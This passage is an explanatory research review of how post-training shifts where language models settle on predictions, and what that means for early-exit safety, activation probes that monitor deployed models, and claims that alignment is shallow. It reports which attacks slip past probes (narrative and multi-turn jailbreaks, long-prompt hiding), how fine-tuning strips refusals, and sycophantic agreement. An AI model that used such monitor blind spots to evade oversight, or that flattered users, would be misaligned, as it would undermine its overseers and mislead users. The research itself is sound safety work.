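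Li and Harris tested when the damage happens by making FlexiDepth run the layers it normally skips. Harmful replies to disguised requests fell to 9.6 per cent when these layers ran only while the model processed the prompt, but stayed at 36.4 per cent when they ran only while it generated the answer. Running all layers throughout brought the rate down to 7.6 per cent, close to the original model's, so the skipping itself caused most of the harm. Judging by the percentages, the versions with restored layers were tested on about 250 prompts and the original comparison used 96, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

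The layers that matter most for refusals may not be the last ones. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone during prompt reading cut harmful replies from 50.0 to 21.9 per cent, while restoring layer 32 alone changed nothing. These figures are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so they are a weak guide to exact layers. Still, there is little reason here to attribute the loss of safety to late settling. Skipping a layer while the model reads a prompt changes the information available to every later token, whether or not any prediction has settled.

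Skipping layers didn't save computation on these prompts. The full model usually refused in a few sentences and averaged 123 tokens per reply, while FlexiDepth averaged 358 and needed nearly twice as much computation in total. DiffSkip fell into repetitive loops in 92 per cent of its replies, so its rate of harmful answers partly reflects this malfunction.

For a developer who wants to keep refusals intact, these results support running every layer on the prompt and exiting early only while the model writes its response. Self-speculative decoding with an exact check is safer still, because it produces the same output as the full model, including refusals. This guarantee applies only to the model that does the checking, which in LayerSkip has been retrained. Elhoushi and colleagues tested the retrained models on knowledge, maths, code and summaries, but not on refusals.

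## What does later settling mean for monitoring a model from the inside?

Later settling probably matters little for most monitors that developers now build on a model's internal states. These monitors mainly detect what a conversation is about, which a model can represent well before its next-token prediction settles. A delay is a bigger problem for a monitor that tries to forecast the model's output before the model writes any of it. No published study appears to have measured both the convergence gap and a monitor's accuracy in the same models, so the evidence for both points is indirect.

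### What a monitor at layer 20 can read

The usual monitor is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind reads one vector and returns a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h_{20} + b).$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the score passes a threshold, the software can block the reply or trigger a closer check. The model computes its vectors anyway, so a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model on the conversation.

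Suppose a user asks a 32-layer chat model how to break into a company's network, and the model refuses. A probe at layer 20 that reads the last token of the prompt could pick up several kinds of information:

- what the input is about, here network intrusion
- what the model represents as true or intended, such as that the request is harmful and calls for a refusal
- which token comes next, such as "I" (for "I'm sorry") or "Sure"

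Twelve layers remain after this reading, and they can still replace a leading "Sure" with "I". Later settling makes such changes more likely, so it makes a forecast of the next token less reliable. The topic of the prompt and a representation of the request as harmful don't depend on what those layers do, although the layers may not use that representation.

Zhou's count of late changes gives a rough idea of how many more errors a forecast would make. If all of the 0.2 extra changes per token in his tuned models came after layer 20, and each affected a token that would otherwise have stayed the same, the forecast would be wrong on about 20 more tokens in every hundred. The real increase should be smaller, because several changes can affect the same token and a token can change back.

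The late layers also add no outside information. For a given text, the final distribution at position $t$ is a fixed function of the layer-20 vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

$$p_{32,t} = G(h_{20,1}, \dots, h_{20,t}).$$

Everything that determines the next-token probabilities is therefore already present at layer 20. If the model settles later, more of the computation in $G$ remains to be done, and a small probe can't do it.

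If a model settles on a token after layer 20, a probe at that layer can still respond to the token on the next pass. A monitor that scores every token therefore loses about one token of warning. That delay is usually harmless if the danger lies in a page of instructions, or in a tool call that the model must write out in full before anything runs. It matters more if the operator wants to predict the model's behavior from the prompt alone.

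Zhou's layer exchanges show that a model's gap can change without changing a probe's scores. Putting base MLPs into a tuned model's late layers narrowed its gap. On the same text, the exchange leaves the vectors just below those layers unchanged, so a probe there would return the same scores. It would detect topics equally well in both models, but it might predict one model's outputs better than the other's. Nobody has tested this with a probe, but the identical scores follow from the architecture.

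### Reading ahead of the prediction

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, give an example of information that can be read from a model's vectors long before it appears in the model's prediction. They gave models a request and a list of tools, such as a calendar or a weather service. For each tool, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of a few example prompts, then matched the vector for each new request to the nearest average. The table compares this method with the logit lens in the base version of Qwen 3 4B, whose last layer is layer 35. Guessing would be right about 29 per cent of the time.

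| Layer | Right tool, nearest average | Right tool, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 51.0% | 29.3% |
| 23 | 58.6% | 30.0% |
| 28 | 61.4% | 28.0% |
| 35 | 62.1% | 62.0% |

At layer 28, the nearest average had nearly reached its peak accuracy, while the lens was still near chance. A tuned lens might have narrowed the gap, and in the base version of Gemma 3 4B the nearest average's advantage had disappeared by layer 27. But the Qwen result shows that the middle layers can be informative even when the prediction settles late.

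A model can also contain information that doesn't reach its output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers planted artificial vectors at layer 6 of a 32-billion-parameter base model. A probe at layer 24 located them 83.1 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 37.7 per cent of the time. With a more favourable setting for the planted vectors, the model's accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent, so it could report them in principle.

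It is harder to tell from a model's internals whether its answer will be correct. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to do this on six chat models answering trivia questions, using the vector at the first token of the answer. At the best layer for each model, the classifiers were right only 68 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 74 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Their AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77, against 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers did better at later layers, so a developer who wants to detect errors has some reason to read those layers.

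### Is the probe reading the model or the prompt?

A probe that predicts a model's behaviour may have learned only which prompts tend to produce it. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the requests to a small text encoder that had no access to the models' internal states. On a standard function-calling test, the encoder identified the right tool 81 per cent of the time, about as often as the best readings of those states. Much of the accuracy of those readings could therefore come from the request itself.

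A stricter test checks whether the reading tracks the model's answer or only the request. Wu and colleagues gave each model the same request twice, with the same ten tools in a different order, and looked at cases where the model's answer changed. A reading that depends only on the request can't change with the answer. In the last layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the reading matched the model's answer for that tool order 172 times and its answer for the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B the count was 76 to 76, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, too close to pass the test they had set in advance.

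No model passed in the middle layers when the reading was taken at the end of the prompt. Gemma came closest, at 148 to 94, but failed a further check on the position of the tools in the list. Qwen passed in a middle layer with the reading taken just after the opening of the answer, but this was tried only after the first results were seen. These results fit the idea that a model's own choice becomes readable in deeper layers and later in the text than the topic of the request does.

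The middle layers still influence the choice. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations to a middle layer made the three models switch to the intended tool in 51 to 140 of 210 pairs, depending on the model and the format of the tool list. A vector that only raised the score of the tool's name did so in 2 to 63 pairs. The middle layers therefore already contain some information about the choice, even if a simple reading can't separate it from the request.

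*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a different control, a smaller model. Its main probe predicted which prompts would make a 70-billion-parameter model derail into an unusual kind of response. The probe's balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never derailed in this way reached 0.72, purely by detecting ambiguous prompts. The large model's vectors added 14 percentage points, though part of that gain may come from the large model representing the prompts better.

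### When late layers overturn the middle ones

A reading from the middle layers that differs from the output can itself be a warning. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small base models eight worked examples, all labeled "cat", followed by an item describing a dog. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and then overrides it. If so, a monitor that compared layer 10 with the output would detect the conflict.

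The evidence that the model had the right answer is weaker than it looks. The scores cover only items whose correct label is "dog", so a lens that favoured "dog" at those layers for any reason would score 100 per cent. Even with balanced labels in the examples, the score fell from about 100 per cent to 49, no better than chance. Liu also undid 89 per cent of the effect by copying attention outputs at five layers from matched runs without the misleading labels. This helps locate the layers where the labels act, but it doesn't show that the middle layers held the right answer.

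Belrose and colleagues provide better support with the tuned lens. They gave three base models incorrect worked examples on a sentence-comparison task and measured accuracy with a calibrated score, which should offset a fixed preference for one label. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

Late layers can also correct a mistake, as they did in Deng's tests. A monitor that treated the middle layers' answer as the model's real answer would raise false alarms in such cases. A conflict between layers is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which layer's answer is correct.

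The layer at which a model commits to an answer gives less warning of an error than the probability the answer reaches. Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens to plot the probability of each model's eventual answer at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers, across 11 datasets. In each of the five models, the two curves rose abruptly at the same layers. The curve for wrong answers levelled off lower.

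Their five models include both Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version. Averaged over all the test sets, the correlation between committing late and being wrong was 0.26 in the base model and 0.23 in the tuned one. In this pair at least, post-training didn't turn late commitment into a useful warning sign. Post-training can also weaken detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty, because tuned models make many more confident errors.

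The idea of using a prediction's whole path through the layers to flag unusual prompts dates back to the tuned lens paper. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They trained outlier detectors on the layer-by-layer answer probabilities from normal prompts. The detectors were perfect or nearly perfect at identifying the tampered prompts on five of nine tasks.

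But a simpler detector, which checked only whether the vector in the middle layer looked unusual, did equally well on those five tasks. It did better than the trajectories on two of the remaining tasks and clearly worse on one. So most of the detection was possible from a single layer, without information about when the prediction settled.

### Probes built for deployed models

Google DeepMind has described probes that informed the monitors now running in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model, only while the model processes the user's input. A late change in what the model is about to write therefore has no direct effect on their scores.

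The table compares the selected probe with a basic linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier that reads the text. The first five rows give the share of attacks each one missed.

| Test set | Selected probe | Basic probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
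| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks worked into a narrative | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe takes the highest score from any short window of tokens. The basic probe misses 99 per cent of attacks and the selected probe misses 3 per cent. Both read the same layer, so this difference comes from how they combine token scores. Few plausible changes in settling depth would change the miss rate that much.

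The selected probe still missed many disguised and gradual attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the uncertain 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

The latest detailed account is Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which describes a probe built for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the vector that enters block 26. It scores every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers compared six probe designs at blocks 23, 26 and 30. Three worked best at block 26 and three at block 30, so the best layer depends partly on the probe.

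They split conversations into chunks, such as one request or one action, and used a language model to label each chunk. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8 per cent compared with 7.2 per cent for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 caught nearly as many harmful conversations as the probe, 92.6 per cent compared with 94.1 per cent, so the probe's main advantage was finding where the harm occurred.

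Many of the recorded conversations used to train this probe came from other models, and Beam only processed the text. Beam had not decided to write it, so the probe must have learned largely to recognise harmful content in what Beam was reading. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, most alerts came before the answer began. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, although at least one attack still succeeded undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

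The probe was worse at detecting the model's own harmful conduct. At a stricter setting, it caught 71 per cent of harmful requests but 62 per cent of harmful assistance. In about two thirds of harmful conversations, the first alert came by the end of the first harmful chunk, and in 28 per cent it came in a later chunk. That delay can last many tokens, so a few extra layers within one token look minor by comparison.

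These results come from test sets and replays, so they don't show how well the probes work on live traffic. Neither team reports results by settling depth or compares the same probe on a base model and its tuned version.

### Choosing layers and updating probes

Some evidence supports reading several layers. Liu and colleagues found that lens readings from all the non-final layers together predicted correct answers better than readings from the final layer alone. The classifier using the non-final layers had many more inputs, so the result doesn't prove that any particular middle layer is better. The production probes described above each read a single layer. The work on overridden answers suggests that combining a middle layer with a late one could catch reversals, but no one seems to have tested this in a deployed monitor.

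Lack of software is no longer an obstacle to monitoring a model from the inside. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes at chosen layers and token positions while a model serves users. A probe can pause generation and stop a request before the next token, or run in parallel with generation without slowing the reply.

Post-training is a good reason to retrain a probe, and there is direct evidence for this. Wu and colleagues swapped the tool averages between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, using the same plain prompt for both. The table gives the share of requests for which each reading gave the right tool. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

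| Layer | Tuned model, own averages | Tuned model, base model's averages | Base model, own averages | Base model, tuned model's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 68% | 53% | 60% | 55% |
| 22 | 62% | 52% | 55% | 51% |
| 33 (last) | 55% | 52% | 57% | 31% |

Keeping an old probe after post-training is like using the base model's averages on the tuned model, which led to a loss of 15 points at layer 17 and only 3 at the last layer. If late settling were the main reason old probes fail, we would expect a larger loss at the last layer than at layer 17. The test used only 150 requests, but it suggests that a probe in the middle layers can go out of date too. Transfer was much weaker when each model used its own prompt format, so the developer should train the new probe on text in the format users will send.

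Testing late layers again after post-training also makes sense, although this advice is an inference. Retesting matters most for probes that predict an error, a refusal or a tool choice, because those depend on what the model does with the prompt. A later layer could be worse for detecting topics if its vector mostly encodes the next token.

A monitor can also do some of the late computation itself. Anthropic has tested safety classifiers made by retraining only the final layers of a model, so they can share the earlier layers with the main model. This takes more compute than a linear probe, but it gives the monitor several layers to compute a classification from the middle vectors.

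Researchers could use Zhou's exchanged models to test whether a wider gap makes a model's output harder to predict from its earlier layers. They could feed the same text to the tuned model and to the hybrid with base late MLPs, then train a separate probe for each model to predict its next token from the vectors just below the exchanged layers. Both probes would get identical inputs. If the hybrid's tokens were easier to predict, even where the two models end up equally confident, the extra late computation would be making the tuned model's output harder to predict.

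## Does later settling show that alignment is shallow?

Later settling doesn't show that alignment is shallow. Researchers use "shallow" for at least four claims about alignment, and the delay bears directly on only one, the claim that alignment is located in the last layers. The delay is also consistent with the opposite interpretation, that more of the model's layers contribute to the output.

| Claim | What one would compare | What would count against it |
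|---|---|---|
| Alignment is a few tokens deep | Base and tuned predictions at each position in a reply | Differences that stay large throughout the reply |
| Alignment teaches style, not knowledge | A tuned model and a lightly adapted base model | Abilities that only extensive post-training provides |
| Alignment sits in the last layers | Base and tuned models layer by layer, or hybrids of the two | Behaviour that depends on changes in earlier layers |
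| Alignment is easy to undo | Behaviour before and after attacks or further training | Behaviour that persists |

Every token passes through every layer, so depth in tokens and depth in layers can vary independently. A change could involve every layer but affect only the first token of a reply, or involve only the last layer but affect every token.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow when it changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to begin a refusal. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer prepared in advance, and fed them to base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position $k$ in the answer they computed

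$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a model's next-token distribution, $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent for Gemma. A base model has been trained on enough ordinary text to continue a refusal once one has begun, so alignment training could make a model look safe just by making that opening likely.

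The early peak isn't unique to safety. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 1,000 varied requests, base and tuned predictions also grew closer as replies went on. Some of this convergence may come from the text itself, because a half-written answer narrows what any model would write next. Comparing two unrelated base models on the same answers would show how much, but neither study appears to include that control.

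Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply turns into a refusal partway through. After this training, the model's predictions differed from the untuned model's at later points in harmful answers, and it often resisted common attacks better.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow in this sense, but its own training method shifts where tuning changes the model's predictions. The model writes an assessment, then a decision, then its response. Its predictions differ from the untuned model's throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the difference fades afterwards.

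In reasoning models, the tokens that matter for refusal may come long after the first ones. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that in six Qwen models, the MLPs contributed little to refusal while the model was reasoning, and much more just before the visible answer.

### Style rather than knowledge

Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

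To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training. Across 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent.

The model learned to sound like an assistant from a small set of examples, but it learned less thoroughly when to refuse. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

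For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues fed replies written by tuned models to the base models and checked how each base model ranked the next token. On average, the tuned model's choice was also the base model's top choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words such as "However", or words from refusals and warnings. Given only three worked examples and a system prompt, some base models matched or beat tuned models in the researchers' tests.

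Although the base and tuned models agree at 77.7 per cent of positions, the first disagreement in a reply would come after about $1/0.223 \approx 4.5$ tokens on average if disagreements occurred at random. The base model agrees at so many later positions partly because it is given the tuned model's text as context. The agreement rate also doesn't show the layer at which each model settles on a token, since two models can choose the same token but settle on it at different depths.

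Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), object that many tasks need a lot of post-training before performance stops improving. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of this dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge". They propose to measure how much information one must add to a model with weights $\theta$ for it to reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

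$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model and may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, so the measure puts different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

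They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, translation and instruction following. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. For comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. But getting the best performance out of a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level.

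These lengths are upper limits, because no general method can find the shortest possible program. They can show that a task needs little added information, but can't prove that it needs a lot. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the hypothesis for good performance on some tasks, but doesn't show how much information the best performance requires. It also doesn't cover refusals or honesty, the parts of alignment that matter most for safety.

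### A coat over the base model, or more of the stack at work?

The delay that Zhou measured is directly relevant to whether alignment sits in the last layers. On one reading, the base model's computation runs as before and the late layers only add an assistant's style, so the prediction settles later.

The other reading is that more layers can still change the tuned model's prediction before it settles. If a base model with 32 layers settles by layer 22 and its tuned version settles by layer 28, six more layers can substantially change the tuned model's prediction. Layer 28 counts as shallow only if one measures depth from the output rather than the input.

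Some evidence seems to support the view that alignment is shallow. Exchanging the MLPs in late layers had the largest effect on the delay. Zhou notes that these layers overlap with layers 16 to 32 of Llama 2, which an earlier study by Zhao, Ziser and Cohen identified as refining the model's representations after instruction tuning. But he calls the overlap suggestive, and warns that predictions can settle later and still depend on earlier layers.

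Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested an extreme version of the claim that alignment is shallow. They left every layer of a Llama 2 base model unchanged and retrained only the unembedding matrix, in the output step, to match the chat version's predictions.

| Model and test | Base | Base with retrained output step | Chat version |
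|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unsafe replies to harmful questions | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, school maths | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, unsafe replies to harmful questions | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B, school maths | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The retrained output step matched the chat model on the safety test. In maths it recovered 53 per cent of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62 per cent at 13B. It also removed almost all of the difference between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, but less of it later on. So in these models, a change after the last layer could reproduce most of what alignment does to the first few tokens.

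That shows what retraining one matrix could achieve, but not how the chat model works, since its own layers may produce the same refusals in another way. A perfect score on one set of harmful questions also doesn't mean that the two models would behave alike on others. And a change can be superficial in location but still large. The retrained matrix has about 131 million entries in Llama 2 7B, or roughly 260 megabytes at two bytes each, far more than the 151-kilobyte programs described above.

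A more direct test is to run the tuned model's late layers after the base model's early layers. If the tuned late layers only added a surface change, they should work equally well after either model's early layers. In Zhou's four-way test, instruction-tuned late layers had only about a third as much effect after base early layers as after tuned ones.

On maths prompts, OpenMath2's late layers worked about as well without the tuned early layers as with them. Post-training can therefore produce a late change that is largely self-sufficient, but instruction tuning usually seems to produce one that depends more on earlier layers.

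This result is evidence against the simple view that alignment is only a surface layer, but it doesn't prove that alignment is deep. As an earlier example showed, late layers could produce the same pattern just by amplifying the lead of whichever answer is already ahead. The delay could also occur because the model takes more layers to convert an answer that the middle layers already contain into output. More layers would then be active without adding much to the answer.

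### Stronger opinions, the same answer retrieval

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds that the largest change from post-training occurs before the layers where the answer becomes visible. The paper uses science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the right and wrong answers separating only after layer 16, which on its own would suggest that the opinion acts late.

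The researchers then pasted vectors from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, so the opinion was already affecting the computation several layers before the lens could detect it. They traced the effect to a small set of early attention heads. Replacing the outputs of four of these heads with those from the opinion-free run cut the share of answers that followed the user from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

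These early heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to retrieve the answer itself. When the researchers moved an early head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a late head's output did. This fits the pointer explanation, since a pointer should lose its meaning in a new context.

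Both groups of heads already exist in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same before and after tuning. Post-training left the late heads' effects almost unchanged but more than doubled those of the strongest early heads.

This is close to the opposite of a surface layer added at the end, because the late components stay the same and receive a stronger signal from earlier ones. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and only the tuned version used a chat template, so some of the increase may come from the format. Still, it is a case where a difference that appears late in a lens reading starts earlier.

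### Refusals under two prompt formats

The evidence on refusals fits the idea that alignment changes how a model uses information it already has. In 18 pairs of base and tuned models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that simple classifiers could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the base models' internal vectors. Post-training didn't systematically make the requests easier to tell apart, but it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusals in every pair.

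To measure that contribution, the researchers read a vector $h$ with the model's own output step and compared the scores $z$ of typical refusal words, $\mathcal{R}$, with those of typical compliance words, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \ln\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \ln\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

An MLP "writes" refusal if adding its output to the residual stream raises this value. The average rise on harmful requests minus the average rise on harmless ones shows how much of the rise is a response to harm.

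In the main comparison, tuned models received their chat template while base models received plain input. The median share of positive refusal writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 per cent in the base models to 64 per cent in the tuned ones. An even spread across layers would put about 25 per cent there, so this looks like strong evidence that alignment training adds refusal mainly in the late layers.

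But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers gave both models in six pairs exactly the same plain text.

| Pair | Total refusal writing: base, tuned | Share in last quarter: base, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 6.2 | 25%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9, 14.7 | 72%, 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7, 1.1 | 33%, 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7, 4.7 | 50%, 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0, 5.6 | 21%, 61% |
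| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7, 7.8 | 20%, 15% |

Total writing still rose in every pair, but the median share from the last quarter rose from about 29 to 33 per cent, a small change compared with the main result. The late concentration therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt format, as the delay in Zhou's replays did. Because this measure relies on the raw logit lens, the totals are probably safer to interpret than the exact depth profiles.

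The late MLPs also respond to information from earlier attention layers. The researchers gave tuned models harmless requests but replaced some earlier attention outputs with those from matched harmful requests, which raised Gemma 4 12B's refusals from 14 to 58 in 100. Refusals fell back to 16 when they also restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs. The same manipulation had almost no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5 9B, so this route isn't equally important in every model.

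These experiments suggest that refusal training teaches the model little that is new, since the base model can already tell the requests apart. But the training's effects don't seem confined to the late layers, because what it adds to the residual stream isn't consistently written late and can depend on attention in earlier layers.

### Reading the input and producing the answer

*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares positions in the text instead of layers. The researchers gave models five kinds of yes-or-no task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. At every layer, they trained classifiers to predict the correct judgement from the model's vectors, separately for the words being judged and for the answer.

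Instruction tuning made the correct judgement much easier to read at the answer. It changed little at the words being judged, where the most informative layer also stayed the same. This fits the results of another experiment, in which blocking attention from the instruction to all later text lowered the models' accuracy by 58 percentage points, but blocking it only to the words being judged lowered accuracy by 4 points.

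Waldis and colleagues link their results to the superficial alignment hypothesis, because tuning seems to change how models express information more than what they take in. This interpretation is reasonable for these tasks, but part of the increase at the answer may be unavoidable. If a classifier reads positions where the model has already written "yes" or "no", it will get better information from a model that answers correctly more often.

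The result also gives little support to the idea that alignment sits in the last layers. Answer tokens, like question tokens, pass through every layer. Task information peaked around the middle layers in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and in the upper third in Qwen2.5. "Production" in this study means a place in the text, so strengthening it could involve changes at any layer.

### What would show that alignment is shallow in layers?

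A convincing test would build hybrids with the lower $k$ layers from the base model and the rest from the tuned one, then measure their behaviour. Writing $Q$ for a score such as the share of appropriate refusals, the hybrid recovers

$$R(k) = \frac{Q_k - Q_{\text{base}}}{Q_{\text{tuned}} - Q_{\text{base}}}$$

of the effect of tuning. If a 32-layer hybrid with 28 base layers still had $R = 0.95$, the last four layers and the output step would be enough for nearly all of the behaviour. If $R$ had already fallen to 0.3 with 16 base layers, the behaviour would depend heavily on changes in the first half.

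If alignment is in the final layers, the reverse hybrid, with tuned lower layers followed by base upper layers, should show almost none of the behaviour. On the narrow task of judging whether a text came from a person or an AI, Laubrock's hybrids matched neither this prediction nor the one for the first hybrid.

Researchers would need to repeat the test for several behaviours, because the result may differ between tone, refusals and honesty. They would also need to let the hybrids write complete replies, because a hybrid might produce the right first token and then revert to the base model's behaviour.

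A larger convergence gap can't replace this test, because later settling is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment to be shallow in layers. If tuned early layers marked the text as an assistant's reply, as in the earlier hypothetical case, even unchanged late layers might settle later, although the alignment began near the input. Training could also change only the last layer in a way that hardly affects the average gap.

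### Why depth in layers is not robustness

The claim that alignment is easy to undo is about how a model behaves under pressure, regardless of where the relevant computation happens. Deliberate attacks can defeat a model's safeguards, and further training can weaken them even when the training has a harmless purpose, as Qi and colleagues and *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) report.

The number of layers a change covers is a poor guide to how many ways there are around it. A change spread over the whole stack could be fragile if every part relied on the same cue. Even a change confined to the last layer could be robust, provided it responded to many independent signs of harm and nobody could alter the weights. This fragility therefore doesn't establish that alignment sits in a thin layer near the output.

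Safeguards that are easy to remove may also be easy to restore. Chen and colleagues added their retrained output step to a model that had lost its safety training and recovered 88 per cent of the alignment effect without reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test. This helps a developer who controls the model, but it does not protect against someone who can remove the output step again.

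The best evidence that depth improves robustness is about depth in tokens, or how far into a reply the effects of alignment extend. Qi and colleagues extended refusals further into replies. They also designed a fine-tuning objective that limits how much the model's predictions for the first few tokens can change, and found that it helped safeguards survive later training. Neither result shows that changing more layers would help.

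No one seems to have tested whether models that settle later are easier or harder to attack. Zhou suggests checking whether the size of the late gap predicts refusals and other behaviour across model families, but released families differ in too many ways for such a correlation to be conclusive.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train three copies of one base model on the same safety examples, updating only the early layers in the first, only the late layers in the second, and all layers in the third. They would train the copies until all three refused ordinary harmful requests equally well, then measure each copy's late gap and test how well its refusals survived standard attacks and further training on harmless data. If the copies differed in their gaps but not in how well their refusals survived, the layer at which a model settles would be a poor guide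 to its safety.
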